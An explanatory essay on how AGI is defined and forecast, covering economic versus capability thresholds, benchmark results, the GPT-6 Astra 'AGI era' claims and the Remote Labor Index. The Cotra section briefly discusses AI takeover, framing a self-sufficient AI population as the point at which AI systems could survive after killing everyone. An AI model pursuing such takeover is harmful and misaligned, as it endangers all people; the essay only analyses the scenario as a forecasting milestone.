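# AGI timelines and the economic thresholds used to define AGI

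## What a forecast of AGI predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could match people at nearly all mental work. Several companies say they intend to build it, and forecasts of its arrival now inform government planning and investment. There is no agreed definition. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine-learning engineer quoted in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, argued that a goal this poorly defined can't be reliably recognised when it is reached.

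Suppose an AI researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no large effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. The researcher is predicting when a system will first appear, and the economist is predicting when the labour market will change, which could be fifteen years later.

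Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about AGI when the definition is held constant. So some of the difference between two forecasts comes from how they define AGI and some from beliefs about the world, and it takes some work to tell the two apart.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

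Sarma and colleagues divide the progress from a laboratory result to a changed society into three stages. The first is capability existence, when a system that can do the task exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. The second is operational deployment, when firms have built that ability into widely used products or workflows but its broad effects have yet to appear. The third is societal transformation, which begins when the ability measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance between states on a significant scale.

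The start of the capability stage is hard to date. A benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) can show that a system performs a narrow task, but the broad abilities that people care most about may be hard to verify in a laboratory. A company could therefore have AGI by some definition before anyone could prove it.

A gap between capability and deployment is already routine. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its deployment. METR's observations date from 23 September and its public summary from 9 November (METR, 2026). Legal, regulatory or strategic reasons could delay the deployment of a more powerful system for much longer.

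The gap between deployment and transformation may be even longer. After American factories began adopting electricity, productivity took decades to rise across the sector. Sarma and colleagues cite that history but warn against relying on it, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once and a sufficiently capable AI system might help deploy itself. The three stages are useful for sorting forecasts, but not for estimating how long each stage will last.

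Some frameworks add a threshold for inputs, such as the computation used to train a model. A regulator can observe inputs more easily than abilities, but the same amount of computation can produce quite different abilities. Sarma and colleagues treat such thresholds as a supplement.

Which stage matters depends on the policy area. A dangerous ability can do harm before it is widely used, so safety and security measures have to be based on what AI can do. Labour and education policy can be based on changes in the economy, which leaves more time to watch and adjust. In wargames that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

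### Three kinds of definition

A system meets a *capability-based* definition when it shows certain abilities in tests, whatever their economic use. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), for example, requires a system to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and defines AGI as a score of 100 percent. The paper states that this score does not directly predict automation or AI's spread through the economy. The definition requires only the capability stage, so a system could meet it the week its developers finished training it, before it had any customers.

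Under a *work-based* definition, a system is AGI if it can do a stated share of paid work, whether or not anyone uses it. The best-known version is in OpenAI's Charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's briefing *AGI* sets the bar at AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work" to the standard of an expert, even on complicated projects that take months. "Automates" could mean that the system can do the work or that it is already doing it. METR evidently means the former, since the same briefing leaves open whether AGI would cause mass unemployment and makes the answer depend partly on adoption, the actual use of a system by firms and workers. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) is more explicit, defining AGI as making it *feasible* to perform all economically valuable work with computation.

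So a work-based definition also needs only the capability stage, even though it is worded in economic terms. The evidence for it is harder to gather. A laboratory can give a model a memory test in an afternoon, but it can't easily find out whether the model could run a six-month project for a client.

An *outcome-based* definition requires an observed economic result, such as profit, output growth or lower employment. METR's briefing gives two examples, a profit threshold and a rate of world economic growth. The profit threshold can be met at deployment, as soon as enough customers pay. The growth threshold is met only once transformation is under way, and so is the definition of *transformative AI*, a related term for AI that changes the economy or society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

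People often lump work-based and outcome-based definitions together as "economic" definitions. The umbrella term is useful, but it hides the step from being able to do a job to having changed the job market, and that step may account for most of the years between the researcher and the economist. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran into this when checking one strong claim against several families of definition. The claim was that current AI already counts as AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, it passed only under definitions that count task performance. The economic family gave no verdict, for want of evidence that AI was replacing labour. That is a sensible result if economic definitions are about outcomes. If they are about ability, the missing evidence is of another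 sort: trials on real work. (Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the exercise is an illustration more than a test.)

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in common use. By the division above, only one, transformative AI, depends on an outcome. The other seven describe what a system can do, whether in cognitive tests, human professions or AI research. An AGI date given without a definition probably refers to a capability rather than an effect on jobs.

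Some definitions of AGI combine capability with economic effect. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind's institute, defines thresholds such as "minimal AGI" by what AI agents can do, but places them according to how the economy changes when agents cross them. Locating these thresholds therefore requires a model of the economy.

### What AI systems can do in December 2026

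METR tracks progress by an AI agent's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given reliability, often 50 percent. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

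These gains are strongest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. The models do worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. According to Imas, the wider economy "seems almost remarkably unchanged".

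### Tasks, jobs and output

A task is a piece of work, such as checking an invoice. An occupation is a set of tasks that one person usually does, such as bookkeeping. AI takes over tasks, and the effect on the occupation depends on which tasks remain and how much more of the product people buy once it gets cheaper.

*Automation* means that a system does a task without a person, while *assistance* means that a person still does it, but faster or better. The same system can do both at once. Suppose each of an agency's ten translators needs an hour per page, half for drafting and half for revising. A system that takes over the drafting automates that task and assists with the job as a whole, so each translator now finishes two pages an hour. If clients order as many pages as before, five translators are enough. If lower prices lead clients to order twice as many, all ten keep their jobs, even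 though the system's abilities are the same.

A system may also pass a capability test at a price no employer would pay. Science News reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model called o3 did very well on a set of abstract visual puzzles, at about $30 a puzzle in an efficient mode and up to about $3,000 in another. Those prices are old, but the problem still applies.

For the economy as a whole, the usual yardstick is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. GDP growth is the yearly percentage change in that value, normally after removing inflation. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. The two are linked by simple arithmetic:

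growth in output ≈ growth in productivity + growth in hours worked

If output per hour rises by 5 percent while total hours fall by 2 percent, the economy grows by about 3 percent. The economy can therefore grow fast while employment falls, and a definition of AGI based on growth may be met on a different date from one based on employment.

Employment can be measured in more than one way. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and the unemployment rate is the share of that group without a job. If 600 of 1,000 adults work, 30 are looking for work and 370 are doing neither, participation is 63 percent and unemployment is just under 5 percent. If 50 of the workers then lose their jobs to AI and all look for new ones, participation stays at 63 percent and unemployment rises to almost 13 percent. If none of them look, participation falls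 to 58 percent and unemployment barely changes. The same job losses can therefore cause a forecast of "higher unemployment" and a forecast of "lower participation" to resolve differently.

Both measures can also miss a change in pay. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment. In Restrepo's long-run model, people may keep doing some work that growth does not depend on, even after machines can do everything of economic value. Their wages settle at the cost of the computation needed to reproduce their work. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero, though the number of jobs could change little.

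### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when a threshold will be crossed. A full timeline is a curve that shows, for each future year, the forecaster's probability that the threshold will have been crossed by then. The curve can only rise or stay flat, and it may level off below 100 percent if the forecaster thinks the threshold might never be crossed. The *median year* is the year when the curve reaches 50 percent.

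"AGI by 2030", with no probability attached, could mean that 2030 is the forecaster's median, that AGI by then is nearly certain, or that it is a possibility worth preparing for. A median year also doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Two people can share a median year while one puts almost all the probability within five years of it and the other spreads it over half a century. If the median year passes without AGI, the forecaster wasn't necessarily wrong, because they gave that outcome an even chance.

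Forecasters can express uncertainty about quantities in the same way. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, predicted the longest 50 percent time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of a figure below about 15 hours and a one in five chance of a figure above about 40. By early March she thought this forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), because METR had estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from a record of about five in January. But METR's margin of error on the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range from 15 to 40 hours in her forecast, and measurements this imprecise can make even an explicit forecast hard to score.

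A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. This is the tool that separates the researcher's claim from the economist's. For any given date,

P(job effect) = P(AGI) × P(job effect if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(job effect if no AGI)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one forecaster thinks AGI is 80 percent likely by the date and a large effect on jobs is 25 percent likely if it comes. Another thinks AGI is 25 percent likely and the effect on jobs is 80 percent likely if it comes. Leaving out the chance of a large effect without AGI, both forecasters arrive at a 20 percent chance of a large effect on jobs, even though they disagree about both of the probabilities behind it. A full forecast should include the chance of an effect without AGI, though. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected AI to have broad societal impact before AGI,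 and if that is right, a large effect on jobs doesn't prove that AGI has arrived.

Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts, because a decision-maker can learn little from a bare probability about what any particular choice would change. Economists have begun to produce some. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes a modest, a substantial and an extreme path of AI abilities up to 2030, and derives what each would imply for GDP, wages, unemployment and the movement of workers between occupations. Whether a path is likely and whether the economic results follow from it are separate questions, so a reader who finds the extreme path implausible can still accept the results derived from it.

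## The parts of an AGI definition

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nearly every word of this definition leaves something unspecified, so two forecasters can both adopt it, interpret it differently, and predict different events that are many years apart.

### The Charter sentence, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" limits how much supervision a system can need, but the Charter doesn't specify the limit. If a contract takes a lawyer an hour to write, and an AI system's draft takes the lawyer 40 minutes to check and repair, the system has saved 20 minutes, and few people would call it autonomous. More people might call it autonomous if the lawyer could read the draft once and sign. Aguilera Briones rates the Charter only "partial" on this point because it names autonomy without giving a condition an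 outsider could check.

The plural "systems" leaves open whether one system has to do everything or whether a collection of specialised programs would count, such as one for tax returns and another for X-rays. Aguilera Briones reads economic definitions as allowing a collection. That reading makes the threshold easier to reach, but it fits poorly with the word "general", which researchers introduced as a contrast to programs with a narrow range. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd describes a general AI as having its many abilities in a single system, as a person does.

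"Outperform" could mean better, faster or cheaper. The Charter doesn't mention cost, whereas HLMI, the threshold in the AI Impacts surveys, requires machines to be better and cheaper than human workers. Todd treats the Charter definition as a hiring test, which AI passes when an employer would prefer it to a person for almost any job. Cost matters under this reading because employers care about price, and one might choose a system whose translations are slightly worse than a professional's but cost a hundredth as much.

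Definitions also differ in which humans they compare the system with. Aguilera Briones lists the median adult, the well-educated adult, the expert in the field and the whole human population, and each gives a different threshold. The choice matters a great deal for skilled work because most adults can't translate Hungarian or prepare a company's accounts. A system could beat the average adult at both and still be worse than everyone who does either for a living. Todd argues that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, since employers don't hire at random.

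One of Todd's readers noted that comparing AI with humans depends on which tools the humans have. A mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and more still with mathematical software. By 2026, many of the people AI is compared with use AI at work. If AI is compared with a translator who uses the latest model, each new model raises the standard that it has to meet.

Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, calls "economically valuable" a value judgement (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). Johnson argues that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. A nanny's work counts, for example, but a parent's probably doesn't, even though a machine would need the same abilities for both. Johnson also asks why economic value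 should define general intelligence at all.

That second objection is stronger against the label than against the forecast. Aguilera Briones points out that a threshold based on work may suit a forecast about labour but doesn't directly measure cognition. A machine can displace a worker because it is cheap and works at scale, without matching the worker's mind, and it can match human minds at things nobody pays for.

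"Work" could mean single tasks or whole jobs. It could include physical work, which METR's definition excludes but the Charter's doesn't. The term also doesn't specify a year. The work people did in 2018 differs a little from the work they do now, and may differ a lot from the work they do in 2040.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a second definition of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". It doesn't mention work, so it belongs with the capability-based definitions, and OpenAI's two definitions could be met in different years. Johnson asks which humans it refers to, what the systems must be smarter at, and with which tools. The Charter leaves nearly the same questions open.

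The idea of judging machines by the jobs they can do is older than OpenAI. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs people ordinarily do. He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. This standard is lower than the Charter's, because acceptable work needn't be better than a person's. The result is a percentage instead of a yes or no, which avoids any argument over the word "most", but the test still requires a list of jobs and a way to weight them.

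### "Most" by tasks, by hours and by wages

Whether an AI system meets a definition of AGI can depend on the weighting the definition uses. In a hypothetical economy, people work a total of 1,000 hours a week across five occupations, each made up of ten tasks. An AI system can do some of these tasks as well as the people who do them now.

| Occupation | Tasks AI can do (of 10) | Hours worked per week | Hours AI could do | Hourly wage |
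| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookkeepers | 9 | 100 | 90 | $25 |
| Translators | 9 | 50 | 45 | $30 |
| Support agents | 8 | 150 | 120 | $18 |
| Nurses | 3 | 350 | 70 | $45 |
| Builders | 1 | 350 | 35 | $35 |

The system can do 30 of the 50 tasks, or 60 percent, so by number of tasks it can do "most" of the work. But those tasks take up only 360 of the 1,000 hours, or 36 percent. Weighted by wages, the share is 29 percent, or $10,135 of the week's $34,700.

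The gap arises because a list of tasks doesn't show how long each one takes or how many people do it. The nurses' three automatable tasks might be keeping records, planning shifts and ordering supplies, which together fill a fifth of their time. Nurses also work many more hours in total than translators do. Counting whole occupations gives two more answers, because the system can do most of the work in three of the five occupations but all of the work in none.

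Excluding physical work changes the result again. Without the nurses and builders, the system can do 87 percent of the tasks, 85 percent of the hours and 86 percent of the work by wages. It now passes "most" on every count, though it would fail a bar of 90 percent on every count too. (Even this exclusion needs a rule. Nurses' record-keeping isn't physical, so removing physical *tasks* would leave some nursing in the total, and removing physical *occupations* takes it all out.)

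These choices can change the forecast date of AGI by years. Suppose the system's share of the work, by hours and by wages, rises by five percentage points a year. The count by tasks has already passed 50 percent, the count by hours will pass it in about three years, and the count by wages will pass it in a little over four. One forecaster could say AGI is here and another that it is four years off, even if they agree about everything the system can do now and later.

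Measuring a system's share of work by wages probably best matches the words "economically valuable", while measuring it by hours is closer to what most people want to know about jobs. Counting tasks is the weakest measure because the result depends on how finely the work is divided. If a system can do bookkeeping, splitting bookkeeping into twenty tasks instead of ten raises the system's share of all tasks, even though neither the system nor the economy has changed.

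### When the work itself changes

A further problem with weighting work by hours or wages is that the weights change as AI gets better at the work. The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, argues that once a technology outperforms people at most economically valuable work, that work will become less valuable, and people will mostly stop doing it and find something else to do.

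Suppose employers in the invented economy give the system all 360 hours of work that it can do. That work becomes very cheap, and the people who used to do it find 360 hours of new work that the system can't do, so people again work a total of 1,000 hours a week. The share of people's paid work that the system can do has fallen from 36 percent to zero, so this way of counting puts AGI further away after successful automation, even though the system is exactly as good as before.

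Togelius uses history to argue that the economic definition of AGI is relative to one time and culture. Somebody living a thousand years ago would have found it hard to believe that few people would one day farm and that many would be management consultants or rheumatologists. A large language model carried back to that period, with a computer and a big battery, would have had little economic use, since it couldn't milk cows or harvest wheat and the economy could support only a few wise advisers. Togelius concludes that the economic definition may be worse than the others for that reason, and that AGI is a useless concept anyway.

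The usual solution is to fix the basket at a base year, as statisticians do when they measure inflation with a fixed list of goods. According to Aguilera Briones, a common threshold in forecasting and risk work is the ability to automate more than 90 percent of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not anyone has adopted the automation. With a 2025 basket, the system in the example stays at 36 percent until it improves, and a forecast made today will still have a definite meaning in 2035.

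This answers the objection as far as measurement goes, but a fixed basket of jobs becomes outdated. By 2045, a system's ability to do the jobs of 2025 may reveal little about whether people can find work. An old enough basket also gives absurd results. In 1700 most people in most countries worked on the land, and tractors and harvesters can now do most of that work, so a definition based on the jobs of 1700 could count those machines as AGI. A definition with a base year therefore still needs some requirement of generality or autonomy.

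Togelius also makes the stronger claim that it is "preposterous" to think any technology would beat people at work they invented in response to that technology. History supports this only for machines that could each do a few things, which left displaced workers many other things to do. A system that learned new jobs as fast as people do might take over the new work as it appeared. Todd expects AI that can do almost everything a person can to be less like a tool and more like an expansion of the labour pool. Whether Togelius is right about the future therefore depends on how well machines can learn work that didn't exist when their developers trained them. Definitions based on a list of present jobs don't test for this, but at least one capability-based definition is meant to.

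### Definitions that test abilities

*Levels of AGI*, a paper that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind first released in 2023, replaces the single threshold with a grid. Its two axes are generality, or the range of tasks a system can do, and performance, or how well it does them. A chess program can reach the top performance level but still be narrow, while an early chatbot was general but weak. The five levels for general systems, from lowest to highest, are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman.

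Morris and colleagues compare systems with skilled adults instead of the general public. In Todd's summary, a competent AGI performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an expert AGI reaches the 90th percentile. The tasks include metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, such as planning or judging how sure one is of an answer. Autonomy has a separate scale, so a system can be competent while people still direct everything it does. The competent level matches what most people have meant by AGI. The paper placed the leading chatbots of its time at the emerging level, below competent, and its 2025 update left them there.

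The grid specifies the comparison group, the exclusion of physical work and the role of autonomy, all of which the Charter leaves open. It does not include a test, though Morris and colleagues describe what future benchmarks would have to cover. Aguilera Briones criticizes this omission because two evaluators could choose different tasks and place the same model at different levels.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead started from tests that psychologists already use on people. Their ten areas come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results. Each area contributes up to ten points. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, and nine points for general knowledge. It got seven for reasoning on new problems, four each for working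 memory and visual processing, three for speed, and none for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

A score of 57 percent is therefore an average of uneven abilities, not a sign that a model is a little over half as good as an adult at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged". *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up such a profile, on the grounds that a severe deficit in one area impairs the whole. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten scores is 5.7 out of 10, but their geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is zero because one of the scores is zero.

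The choice of average greatly affects a timeline but not what counts as AGI, because the two averages agree at 100 percent. On the arithmetic mean, a straight line through 27 in 2023 and 57 in 2025 reaches 100 in about 2028. On the geometric mean, both models score zero, so there is no trend to extend. The remaining points may also be the hardest to gain. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their project page in August 2026, so the line rests on two scores, and the newer one is more than a year old.

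In 2019, François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for, rather than how well it performs. If one person becomes a strong chess player after 100 games and another needs 100,000 to reach the same level, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Developers can give a system high skill by using enough training data, so on this view skill is poor evidence of intelligence.

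The foundation that runs the benchmarks applies the same idea to AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition comes closest to the question Togelius raised about new work. The newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public on the games and used the median number of actions needed to finish each level as the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. An AI that solves a level by trying everything will use far more actions than the baseline.

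The obvious criticism is that the benchmark measures skill at one kind of puzzle. Aguilera Briones gives the standard answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them must lack something real. That may be true, but it doesn't settle what to conclude when a system passes, as one did in September 2026.

### Greg Brockman and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, OpenAI president Greg Brockman called the model a generational leap and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

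In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) cites a report in The New Stack that Brockman thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" but admitted that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked for a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler takes this to mean that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently used almost the same phrase on a podcast.

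Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less careful and wrote three days later, in September, that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and the critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI (Fortune, 2026). Huang had also said in March that AGI "has already been achieved" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). His two statements are consistent only if he meant different things by AGI.

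Astra clearly meets the loosest definition, a system that beats an educated adult at many mental tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of a set of research-level mathematics problems and two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. But Astra wasn't the first system to meet that definition. The same post gives higher scores to Claude Fable 5.1, a rival model from Anthropic, on a broad index of AI ability and on a very hard general exam. If Astra marks the arrival of AGI, something more specific must set it apart. Brockman stressed its use of computers, such as working through spreadsheets and web pages very quickly.

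The Charter definition is the natural one to apply to an OpenAI model, and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted it beside Brockman's remark. If "work" includes physical work and is weighted by hours, Astra almost certainly doesn't meet the definition, because it operates software and a very large share of the world's working hours is spent on jobs like nursing, building, cooking and driving. The evidence on desk work is thinner. Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, more than twice its predecessor's 18.1. It scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. These are fast gains, but nobody has shown what share of paid desk work either test represents, so the scores can't establish whether Astra meets the Charter's threshold of "most" work. A threshold of 90 percent of the roles of 2025 is higher, and nothing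 in these results suggests that Astra meets it.

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones gave "no verdict" on economic definitions, citing a lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. Requiring such evidence may seem too strict for the Charter, which is about ability, but its definition doesn't specify the occupations, the quality of work or the amount of supervision. That leaves little to test, so employers' decisions would be the most persuasive evidence available. Widespread replacement would support a claim of AGI, but its absence might only mean that firms are slow to adopt AI. Todd, writing some months before Astra, was less cautious and thought that AI had plainly not met the Charter definition, because employers would still rather hire a person for most jobs.

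The last published rating on DeepMind's grid was "emerging", and it applied to older systems. Todd's list from early 2026 names the obstacles to a "competent" rating: managing tasks that take more than a couple of days, navigating websites, dealing with people who are trying to cheat, and learning from experience over more than about a week. Astra has clearly made progress on some of these. It completes long computer tasks much better than its predecessor, and in OpenAI's coding software it can keep searchable notes when a job outgrows its working memory. Someone could test whether it now matches the median skilled person across a wide range of tasks, but they would first have to choose the tasks.

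Nobody seems to have published a score for Astra on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues designed, but it would probably fail. Passing requires full marks in every area, and GPT-5 got none for storing new memories. Searchable notes might not earn many marks in that area, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the underlying ability rather than tasks that a system can solve with a workaround. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

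Astra passed the test for Chollet's definition, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, while the best earlier model in OpenAI's table scored 30.2 percent. In the setup that produced this score, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and it calls the result a step change.

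The foundation gives two reasons, one stronger than the other. When it launched the benchmark, before it knew the result, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. This is a fair reading of its own definition, which requires the ability to learn *any* human skill. Marcus makes the same point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

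The other reason concerns the software around the model. Astra scored 99.9 percent in a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. In the foundation's standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, the best score was 62.7 percent, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. This reason is harder to defend, because customers buy a model together with the software that makes it work, and a person taking the test would keep their memory between moves. Which score counts depends on whether the word "systems" includes that software, and for a forecast about work the higher score seems more relevant.

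The result also makes part of Aguilera Briones's analysis out of date. Aguilera Briones found that the claim that AGI had arrived failed under the skill-acquisition definitions, citing a best competition score of 24 percent on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 95 percent on that benchmark, though under different conditions. The argument that AI can't do the puzzles no longer holds, which leaves the argument that doing them isn't enough to qualify as AGI.

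The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts that AGI is here and accuses independent critics of raising the threshold for it. One example is Marcus, who co-authored the ten-area test but now points to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. Forrester has a point about consistency, since a critic who changes tests after each success is hard to take seriously. But this doesn't help Brockman much, because the tests that give a clear "no" or "not shown" here all existed before Astra did.

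Aguilera Briones's framework helps explain why the argument continues. It grades each definition as low, partial or high on whether independent people can turn it into a test, whether it requires breadth, whether it is explicit about autonomy, whether it names a comparison group, and whether it keeps its meaning over time. The Charter gets "partial" on all five. The loose definition that Astra most easily meets gets "low" on four, since whoever makes the claim can pick the tasks afterwards. The ten-area test and Chollet's definition do best, with three "high" grades each.

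A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who can revise it, who gains from the verdict and who certifies that verdict. OpenAI wrote the Charter definition, can change its wording, builds the systems it applies to and has money at stake either way. There is no appointed judge, so Brockman had nobody but users to leave the decision to. OpenAI's emphasis has already shifted. AGI plays a smaller part in the new company principles Altman published in April 2026, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported. None of this makes the Charter definition wrong, and Aguilera Briones doesn't claim that it does.

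### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

In January 2026, after another round of claims that AGI had already arrived, Ajeya Cotra proposed an alternative milestone in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, a completely self-sufficient AI population. Such a population would consist of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, and could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

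Cotra didn't think Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the model under discussion at the time, met the Charter definition, since it couldn't yet do some useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. But Cotra didn't find the dispute very interesting, because phrases like "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" mean very different things to different readers.

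Self-sufficiency settles most of the questions the Charter leaves open. The AI population must do all of the work in one chain of production, rather than "most" of the work in an economy, so there is no need to decide how much each kind of work counts. The work is physical as well as mental, including mining quartz, making silicon wafers, etching chips, constructing buildings and repairing the power grid. No humans are alive to supervise it. The test is whether the machines keep running, not how they compare with a median or an expert human. The systems must do whatever their survival requires, including new science when old sources of materials run out, so the definition doesn't rely on a set of jobs that could go out of date.

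It may still be unclear when Cotra's milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, has been reached. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, many robots are at work, and nobody can tell whether the few remaining people are indispensable, or test it by removing them. But it is much easier to see how far today's systems are from this milestone than from the Charter's definition. Cotra thinks that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, and suspects that many people who believe we already have AGI would find that forecast crazy. If so, what they call "AGI" is very different from Cotra's milestone.

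The milestone doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of definition. It requires more than ability, because companies might have AI that could run a power station and still leave the job to people. Somebody has to build the robots and put them to work. Yet it requires no particular profit, growth rate or level of employment. Cotra chose it to judge whether AI could take over the world, since AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would be destroying themselves too. It is probably too late a marker for forecasting employment, because machines could replace a great many office workers while people still mined the quartz.

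Cotra counts the dependence on deployment as an advantage. Once AI can handle every step of its own production, the companies involved will race to use it, and Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Cotra's reasons are specific to that industry, which has few consumer regulations, likes new technology and is already automating its own research as fast as it can. Hospitals, schools and courts differ on all three counts, so someone could accept Cotra's whole forecast and still expect most of the labour market to change much later.

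## Testing AI systems on paid work

To test whether an AI system meets a work-based definition of AGI, researchers must choose a sample of paid work, have the system do it, and decide how good the result needs to be. Several groups have built such tests, but they give very different impressions of the same models, mostly because they sample different work.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. It consists of 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed for pay. To assemble it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They dropped categories that didn't suit a standardised test, including physical work (such as local photography), work whose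 results take time to show (such as moving a website up the search rankings), and work that judges couldn't easily inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming).

They then recruited 358 experienced freelancers, bought 550 samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, and added a few dozen projects from elsewhere. After several rounds of checking, 240 projects in 23 categories remained. Each has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and in another, a tree-care company wants a 60-second animated advertisement. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on each project, though half the projects took 11.5 hours or less. Together the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000.

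RLI leaves out back-end work, which probably lowers current models' scores because they are good at programming. It also leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that involves dealing with clients or colleagues, which probably raises their scores.

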